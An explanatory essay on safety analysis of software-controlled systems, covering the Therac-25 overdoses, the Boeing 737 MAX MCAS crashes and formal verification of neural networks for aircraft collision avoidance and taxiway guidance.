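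The second known error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator had used the field-light position to aim, then pressed "set" to move the turntable back for treatment. During setup, a routine ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a one-byte variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if this variable was not zero. One byte can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner report that the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. The full 25 MeV beam came on with only the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications of the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it.

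### The barriers that were left

The machine still had its dose monitors and its operators, but the fourth step of an energy trace would have raised doubts about both. The monitors were ion chambers, which read far too low because such a concentrated beam saturated them, so the beam in effect disabled the instrument meant to detect it. At Tyler, the display showed that only 6 of 202 units had been delivered. The operator saw an apparent underdose, pressed "P" to proceed and gave the patient a second dose. This was the normal response because operators had learned that dose-rate malfunctions were harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 of them on some days. The intercom at Tyler was broken that day, and the video monitor was unplugged.

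After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the clinic's consultant recommended that AECL add a sensor, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it, and four of the six overdoses happened after the regulator's request.

The sensor would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the correct position for electrons but the beam was wrong. Prevention at Tyler required an interlock that compared the actual beam with the actual turntable position, without relying on the software for either. AECL's final changes covered both cases. They included a turntable sensor, an interlock between the turntable and a bending magnet, and a hardware circuit that cut the beam after one excessive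 pulse.

Investigators who use MORT next ask why AECL ignored the advice, which an energy trace doesn't explain. The Joint Research Centre (2018), the European Commission's science service, describes a procedure in which the energy trace identifies the barriers and analysts then use the MORT tree to question how managers put them in place. For the Therac-25, analysts would find that AECL had no procedure for following up every reported injury.

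### Probabilities with no basis

AECL carried out a fault-tree analysis in March 1983, before any of the accidents. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the box "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the box "Computer selects wrong mode", but did not justify either number in its report.

Its stated assumptions suggest what the figures might have covered. The analysts left out any remaining programming errors because testing had reduced them. They attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances, such as alpha particles striking a chip. Their fault tree therefore included failures of the computer but not errors in its program. The errors behind the Tyler and Yakima overdoses were systematic software faults that required no hardware failure, so the analysis excluded them.

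Testing could not have supplied the numbers either. AECL's quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, by which he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the 3/λ rule, 2,700 hours without a failure would support a rate of about 10⁻³ per hour. Supporting a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 750 million hours without a failure, and supporting 10⁻¹¹ would take 300 billion hours, or about 34 million years.

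The machines' operating record also counted against AECL's figures. Even if all eleven machines had run day and night from the start of 1983 until regulators halted routine use in February 1987, they would have accumulated only about 400,000 hours. Investigators traced three overdoses to software, a rate of at least one per 130,000 hours or so. If AECL meant 4 × 10⁻⁹ as an hourly rate, the figure implied one per 250 million hours.

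Another of AECL's numbers may have delayed discovery of the problem. The company blamed the Hamilton overdose on a microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch logic and wrote to hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff did not believe that the machine had overdosed her, and their physicist later cited the letter as one reason.

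After the accidents, a new safety analysis used a fault tree that assigned every software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car, but they accept that the tree was useful for showing which single failures and combinations led to harm. An outside consultant also inspected the code for scanning and energy selection and found no faulty path, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. AECL rightly added hardware interlocks for both functions, a decision that didn't depend on the 10⁻⁴ figure.

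### Grading software by what it controls

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, avoids assigning such probabilities. Under its rules, the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with a *software control category*, which describes how directly the software controls the hazard. The result is a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

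| Control category | The software's role | Index if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anything else to detect a problem and step in | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but independent mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant, independent protection against each hazard | 2 |
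| 4. Influential | Provides safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety-related information | 5 |

The index determines the *level of rigour*, the minimum set of tasks that developers must complete. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing specific to safety. If developers skip the tasks at index 1, the programme must record a high risk and find someone with the authority to accept it.

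The Therac-25's beam control would belong in category 1. The Therac-20's beam control would belong in category 2 or 3, depending on how redundant its protection was, even though the two programs shared an error. The category therefore depends on the surrounding machine as well as the code. Adding one interlock would not reduce the required work much, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1 when a failure could kill someone. That seems prudent, since an interlock can fail too.

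*MIL-STD-882E* also ranks remedies. Designers should eliminate the hazard if they can. Otherwise they should reduce it by, in order of preference, changing the design, adding protective devices or adding warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for the two most severe classes of hazard. After the second Tyler overdose, AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open. The FDA rejected the letter because it didn't describe the defect or the danger.

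### US defence guidance on machine learning

An engineer can assign a control category to a learned component without knowing how it works. The tasks required at index 1 are harder, because they include analysing requirements and code, which reveal little about a neural network. Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

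In a 2023 conference talk, Green noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. The Department of Defense issued an amendment that September, but its purpose was to reduce harm to civilians. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended version as current. In their briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon engineers DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the Department approved it.

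Meanwhile, the Department is adding guidance to supplement the standard. *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes training that includes a criticality index for machine-learning functions and a separate set of level-of-rigour tasks for AI, which cover matters such as choosing training data and measuring performance. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (DSIAC, 2024), a webinar on a similar project by the Army's aviation safety staff, criticises current policy for lacking detailed guidance. Better data tasks would help, but completing them doesn't show how often a network will be wrong, just as level A work doesn't show how often brake software will fail.

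### What a barrier can hold back

A physical barrier avoids the question of specification. A circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse works whether the command came from a race condition, an overflowing counter or a neural network. The FDA relied on this reasoning in 1987, and a regulator could apply it to a learned controller. FDA official Ed Miller wrote that the agency could not be certain of having found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

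The argument holds only if the barrier can withstand the most energy the machine can produce, it acts quickly enough, and the controller cannot switch it off. The Therac-25's original dose shut-off was too slow because it needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, that where hardware backups survive they are often under software control, and an energy trace that counts such a backup as independent is wrong.

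Kroll and Berzins describe a software counterpart, in which engineers bound the region where a learned system may operate and argue that any behaviour inside it is safe. They warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. The warning also applies to hardware limits. An interlock can stop 20,000 rads, but it can't ensure that 180 rads is the right dose for the patient or that the beam is pointing at the tumour, so safety inside the limit still depends on the controller's decisions.

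Some harm involves no excess energy. At their first meeting, Therac-25 users also discussed faults that gave patients 10 to 30 per cent too little radiation, according to Leveson and Turner. An underdose can leave a tumour alive, and no barrier against radiation will prevent that. A program that reads scans and misses a cancer has no dangerous energy to trace. Primatech concedes that not every hazard reduces to energy. A barrier against a wrong diagnosis would have to detect the error, which would require the knowledge that the program lacked.

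*MIL-STD-882E* does cover information, but its requirements can be lenient. A diagnostic program that only advises a doctor could fall into category 4, where even a potentially fatal error requires no analysis of the design or code. That is reasonable if the doctor checks the advice independently. But Kroll and Berzins cite extensive research showing that people often supervise automated systems badly, because they come to depend on the machine, tire of its alarms or lose their skills through lack of practice.

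## The Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor's failure passing through correct software

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had an automatic function that could move the tail surface. If it did so by mistake, Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and correct the movement within seconds. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board. The software had no learned parts, and it moved the tail surface as its written requirements specified.

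### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, explains that MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

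MCAS moved the stabilizer only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on any flight. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the angle still appeared too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

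The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a repaired sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because the repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew worked out that they should cut power to the stabilizer motor, and they landed safely. The crew of the flight that crashed never cut the power. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and by the end the pilots were pulling on the column with over 100 pounds of force, against a regulatory limit of 75.

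On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. This crew did cut power to the stabilizer, but it was already well out of position and, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary findings, the crew could not move it by hand. Shortly before the crash, the power was back on and MCAS acted again.

Not everyone would call the software correct. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, including that it have no objectionable interaction with the piloting of the aircraft. That requirement is reasonable, but nobody can check it by testing the code alone.

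### A worksheet for a failing sensor

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways in which a component can fail. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, gives the example of a valve, which may stick open or stick shut. Each failure mode gets a row on a worksheet, with columns for its causes, effects, severity, rate and means of detection. A shortened, illustrative worksheet for the MAX's sensor might look like this:

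| Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the aircraft | What the crew would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | The computer rejects the input | MCAS does not act | A fault message |
| Reads too low | The computer accepts a wrong angle | Stall warning and MCAS may come too late | Perhaps nothing until the instruments disagree |
| Reads too high | The computer accepts a wrong angle | False stall warning, wrong airspeed and altitude on one side, repeated nose-down movements | Several alarms at once, none of which mentions MCAS |

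Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault for the second sensor's error, while US investigators blamed a bird strike. The cause can remain uncertain because both possibilities lead to the bottom row.

Some analysts also rank the failures by criticality, which turns FMEA into FMECA. Car makers have traditionally scored severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the three scores. This can rank a nuisance above a fatal failure, since a nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 4 gets 60, while a fatal failure with scores of 10, 1 and 5 gets 50. Thomas observes that most FMEAs rely on intuition and judgement anyway.

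Boeing did not have to carry out an FMEA for an unwanted MCAS movement because it had rated this hazard "major". According to KNKT, the rules required an FMEA and a fault tree only for the two higher severity classes. KNKT believes that an FMEA would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. That seems right, since the bottom row lists all the effects of a false reading together. But an analyst who expected pilots to cope would still have rated the row low in severity.

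Boeing did analyse sensor failures in a separate study of single and multiple failures across the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the study covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing judged that combination potentially catastrophic but too improbable to matter. It did not update the study when it added MCAS, because the worst case already had the highest severity rating. The study therefore had no separate entry for a false reading from one sensor alone, which was far more likely.

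### Computing how failures spread

An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. A system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs, too many to follow by hand, and a design change can alter many rows of the FMEA table. Researchers, many of them at the University of York, therefore replaced the written descriptions of each failure's effects with short rules that a program can link together.

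They needed standard names for the ways in which software can go wrong. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted HAZOP, a method from the process industries in which a team examines each pipe and asks what would happen with, for example, no flow or reverse flow. His version, SHARD, puts similar questions to each flow of information in a software design. Its guide words fit the command that MCAS sends to the stabilizer:

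| Guide word | Meaning for the nose-down command |
|---|---|
| Omission | No command when the nose is too high |
| Commission | A command when the nose is not too high |
| Early | The command comes before the angle reaches the threshold |
| Late | The command comes after the aircraft has begun to stall |
| Value | The command moves the stabilizer by the wrong amount |

The guide words help people ask questions, but a program also needs a description of what each component does with a failure that reaches it. In FPTN, a notation by Peter Fenelon and John McDermid, each component is a box containing logical equations. An equation might define the output as late if the input is late OR the processor is overloaded.

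Malcolm Wallace's calculus, FPTC, instead gives each component a list of rules for when it creates a failure, passes it on, changes it into another type or absorbs it. HiP-HOPS, by Yiannis Papadopoulos and McDermid, works backwards from a hazard through the components' failure equations to build fault trees, then converts the trees into FMEA tables. The error annex of AADL, a standard language for describing system designs, lets engineers attach failure rules to a model they also use for other purposes. Delange and colleagues used the annex for their wheel brakes.

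Here are simplified rules for the MAX in the style of Wallace's calculus:

```
Angle sensor       (miscalibrated)  ->  high
Air data unit      high             ->  high
Stall warning      high             ->  commission
Speed display      high             ->  value
MCAS               high             ->  commission
Stabilizer motor   commission       ->  commission
Pilots             commission       ->  normal  (Boeing's assumption)
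```

"High" is a kind of value failure, listed as a separate type because a reading that is too low would not trigger MCAS. The program starts with every connection normal, applies the rules and records each new failure type that reaches a connection, repeating until nothing new appears. With L connections and F failure types, it can add at most L × F entries, so it always stops, even if the design contains a loop. The MAX design contains a loop because the pilots' trim switches reset MCAS, which then acts again.

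In this example, the false reading passes through the air data unit unchanged. MCAS turns it into a commission failure, an unwanted command, which the motor carries out. MCAS is working as specified, so searching it for coding errors would not reveal the problem. Applying the rules does, and also shows that the same reading sets off a false stall warning and disturbs the speed display.

The last rule determines whether the aircraft is in danger. If the pilots turn commission back into normal flight, the failure goes no further, but if they respond late or only partly, it reaches the aircraft's flight path. No algorithm can determine which of those two rules is correct, so somebody has to find out how pilots actually behave.

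The calculation also leaves out how often a failure happens. The first unwanted command puts "commission" on the list, and 19 more don't change the list. An analyst who suspected that repetition mattered would have to add "repeated commission" as a new type. Boeing's engineers made the same simplification without using a calculus. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that they considered several false activations no worse than one, because they assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each.

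### Four seconds

Boeing's "major" rating therefore depended on how pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise an unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would promptly trim away the extra force and would follow memorised procedures. The guidance told test pilots to allow one second to recognise a failure and three more to react, and manufacturers appear to have adopted those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so Boeing expected it to travel a little over one degree before a pilot stopped it.

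The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these response times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer delays, even for events the pilots expected. A test pilot who knows which failure is coming is also a poor substitute for a crew on an ordinary flight.

On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, which fits the assumption, but he did not use the trim switches until the stabilizer had been moving for ten seconds. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back would have interrupted an electric nose-down command. On the MAX, Boeing disabled that cutout whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS could not have worked otherwise.

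Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but according to the NTSB, it moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. In terms of the rules above, it introduced the failure at the motor, after the point where the sensor reading also goes to the stall warning and the displays. The simulator pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn. The crews who crashed also had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, and their manuals did not describe MCAS.

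The rating determined how reliable the sensor had to be. Boeing told KNKT of 25 false stall warnings on 737s in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures. That is about one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. One sensor easily met the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major failure, but would have had no margin against the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous one. If the failure had been rated catastrophic, the FAA's rule against single failures would have excluded the design regardless of the sensor's record. Accepting one sensor was therefore consistent with the rating the engineers had. The mistake was made in the first step, when somebody rating the hazard assumed too much of the pilots, and the later steps carried it through to the code.

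Boeing rated the same failure as "hazardous" outside the range of normal flight. To meet the 10⁻⁷ target there, it multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the failure's own probability had to be no higher than 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The multiplication also assumes that the two events are independent, which is doubtful if a false MCAS command can push the aircraft out of normal flight.

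### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

When Boeing first assessed MCAS in 2012, the function could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests later showed that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit stayed at about 0.65 degrees.

The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so the original limit would have stopped it after about 2.2 seconds, before a pilot was expected to respond. The new limit allowed more than nine seconds of movement, which matches the nine and ten seconds recorded at the start of the two accident sequences. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. Reaching that position would have taken seven uncorrected activations under the original limit, but KNKT calculates that two were enough under the new one.

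Boeing reviewed the hazard rating after the change and left it at "major", reasoning that high speed was the critical case and that little had changed there. KNKT's report is inconsistent about the evidence for low speed. It cites a Boeing record in which pilots tried the full 2.5-degree movement in the simulator and rated it "minor", but its own analysis states that Boeing never simulated that movement.

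A propagation model would not have flagged the change either. The rule for MCAS, "high → commission", is the same at 0.6 degrees as at 2.5, because the guide word records the type of failure, not its size. Someone has to notice that the design has changed and reassess the severity, which is one purpose of traceability. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's system safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the requirements, and it found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after that revision. Revision C contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

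### Who checked, and who knew

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to the companies it regulates. Under the Organization Designation Authorization scheme, which Boeing joined in 2009, a manufacturer appoints its own employees to decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules. A 2011 government audit found that such employees made about 90 per cent of the compliance decisions for one manufacturer's new aircraft.

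For the MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It first reviewed the system safety documents related to MCAS itself, then delegated those too. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

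Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the larger stabilizer movement and gave the agency an updated system description. But Boeing did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so the flight-control specialists "may not have been aware of the design change", according to KNKT. The assumptions about pilots were in internal Boeing documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design.

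Another FAA group, the Flight Standardization Board, decided what training pilots would need. In March 2016, the month Boeing raised the limit, it proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because the function worked in the background. The FAA agreed, but nobody recorded the reasoning in the meeting minutes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the Board was not fully aware of what MCAS did. The Board's July 2017 report on the differences between the MAX and its predecessor did not mention MCAS.

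Opinions differ on how far delegation was to blame. The House investigation named "conflicted representation" as one of five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. But it noted that most aviation authorities delegate such work, and held that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

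The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. This is plausible for the reliance on a single sensor and the larger stabilizer movement, which a specialist might well have questioned. It is less convincing for the four-second reaction time, because Boeing followed the FAA's published guidance and an FAA reviewer could easily have approved the same figure.

### The 2020 law and the redesign

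Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the House committee took as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It prohibits the FAA from delegating compliance findings on an airliner's critical design features until the agency has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work.

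Congress also told the FAA to require new safety assessments for significant changes to existing airliners. The assessments must use realistic pilot response times, and manufacturers must update the assessments when the design changes again. Together these provisions address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on someone determining how quickly pilots realistically respond.

In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the size of the stabilizer movements as separate safety issues, and Boeing changed the software to address each. According to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control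 column.

The use of both sensors replaces one propagation rule with two:

```
MCAS   high, normal   ->  omission
MCAS   high, high     ->  commission
```

One false reading now makes MCAS stay off, and Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as "minor". The dangerous command now requires both sensors to be wrong in the same way, so common causes, such as the same calibration error on both, still need checking.

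Analysts can write such rules because an angle of attack is a single number, which can go wrong in few ways besides being missing, late, too high or too low. Even so, the number of combinations grows quickly as a component's inputs increase. With the five guide words and "normal", two inputs have 36 possible combinations, and ten have about 60 million. Analysts can keep this manageable by grouping cases that have the same effect, but they first need a finite list of failure types for each component. For a neural network that processes camera images, drawing up that list is itself a research problem.

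## Neural networks in aircraft: collision avoidance from a table, runway guidance from a camera

Similar neural networks can help an aircraft avoid others in flight or steer it along a taxiway, but the two uses pose different problems for an assessor. Researchers trained the collision-avoidance networks to reproduce a table, so anyone can look up the correct output for every entry. There is no table or formula for determining which camera images show a runway, or how far the aircraft was from the centre line when the camera took them.

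### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to replace TCAS II, the current system. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to each possible next state with some probability, and calculated a table of scores for every action in every state. About once a second, the system looks up the current state in the table and picks the action with the best score.

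*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a state by seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The system can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict".

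The table is too big for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at 4 GiB of memory or more, even after designers thinned the table out by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time to lost separation (nine values). Together they need less than 3 MB. However, a network may give different advice from the table, and inspecting its weights doesn't reveal where.

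### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which nodes return zero, the network reduces to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then determine whether any input satisfies a given set of linear conditions. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ such choices, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try in turn.

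Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most case splits. The user states a property, and the solver looks for an input that violates it. It starts with values that may violate some ReLU relations and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem only if a node keeps needing repair, creating one case with the node active and one with it at zero. During the search, it also narrows the range of values each node can take, which often settles the remaining nodes without a split.

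A network with two hidden nodes shows why this helps. Let the output be ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and let the property be that inputs between 0 and 1 never produce an output above 2. The solver looks for an x in that range with an output above 2. Since x is not negative, the first node must return x and the second must return zero. The output is therefore x, which cannot exceed 1. No violation exists, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, and the solver never had to split a node. On the real networks, it often needed to split only about a tenth of the nodes.

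One of the ten properties that the team tested covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. It applies under these conditions:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost directly opposite.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960.

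The network must not then give "clear of conflict" the best score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours of computing.

This result is much stronger than any number of tests could give, but it concerns a narrow requirement. At those speeds, the two aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A system that always turned too late could satisfy the property.

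Of the other properties, one failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. The solver ran out of time on another, that a network would never advise a strong turn when vertical separation was large. A third search found an input for which a network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues list exact arithmetic and independently checkable proofs as future work.

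### From single answers to whole encounters

Each of these properties concerns one output for one input. In flight, the advice changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next input, so a series of individually reasonable outputs can still end in a collision. Analyzing this whole cycle is called *closed-loop analysis*.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whether the neural network version of the system could allow a near mid-air collision, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They divided all such collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards in one-second steps to check whether any encounter that began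 outside the system's range of 60,760 feet could end in one. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the aircraft's position, speed and heading before passing them to the network.

The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range.

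They did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft itself flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It doesn't cover the original networks, and the result doesn't hold just below that speed range, where they found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Random testing would have made the networks look safer. Developers had earlier tested them in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of that size under their own assumptions and found an average of 17 collisions per batch (one in about 88,000 encounters) when both aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 per batch (one in about 21 million) when the height difference was changing.

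Judging collision avoidance by how much it reduces overall risk is fair when the intruder is hostile, because no system can escape a faster aircraft that chases it. These intruders flew straight, so that reasoning does not excuse the collisions. It is harder to tell whether the networks or the table caused them. In one case, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came into range and was hit anyway. A perfect copy of the table might do no better, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. Comparing the networks with the table can verify that they match, but it cannot show whether the table gives good advice, which is a matter of validation.

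### Keeping the table for the exceptions

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the table as the specification and aimed to guarantee that the network agreed with it. They divided the possible states into boxes, with neighbouring table entries at the corners, and required the network to give only advice that the table gave for that box. Where solvers could not prove this, the team stored that part of the table on board. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the aircraft's current state is in a stored box, and uses the table if it is and the network if it is not.

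A tool called DeepPoly checked most boxes in about 15 minutes. It overestimates the range of outputs a network can produce, so it can prove agreement but not disagreement. Reluplex and a similar solver took two to three days to check the remaining boxes. The stored extracts took up only 162 kB for one design and 39 kB for another.

The demonstration covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at the same height and each at one fixed speed. Including the table's other speeds would raise the number to 36.8 million. The table gives a single piece of advice for 87 per cent of boxes. In the others, which lie near the boundaries between one piece of advice and another, the guarantee allows the network to give any of the advice found at the box's corners.

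Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source imitations of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every table entry and stored each one the networks got wrong. The turn networks were right for 99.65 per cent of about 2.2 million entries, and the climb networks for 97.77 per cent of about 36 million. Including the stored exceptions, the turn system takes about 5 MB and the climb system about 234 MB, and both match the table on every entry.

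That guarantee holds only at the table's entries. Between entries, their system rounds the aircraft's state to the nearest one, whereas the original design interpolates. The turn table has 41 bearings around the circle, about 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by more than 4 degrees. But rounding also leaves a finite list of inputs, which made Bak and Tran's backward search possible. A developer could therefore combine the two methods, guaranteeing every answer and then checking how a sequence of answers affects the aircraft.

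The turn system in this study also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The team estimates that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the table, compared with 53,792 here, so the memory figures are weak evidence about a production system.

This design depends on having the table. A badly trained network would need more memory to store its exceptions, but the system's answers would still match the table. The design also preserves traceability, because each table entry is both a requirement and a test.

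### A camera on the taxiway

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Most are noise, but nobody can list the meaningful ones, because a single position on the taxiway can look different in every combination of light, weather and dirt on the lens. A system that finds the runway during a landing has the same difficulty, and the aircraft cannot stop while the camera takes another image.

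Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling the images at all. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test pictures, sorted the true and estimated positions into a few classes, and counted how often the network confused one with another. Here are their counts for the aircraft's heading:

| True heading | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right | Share correct |
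|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 96% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 52% |

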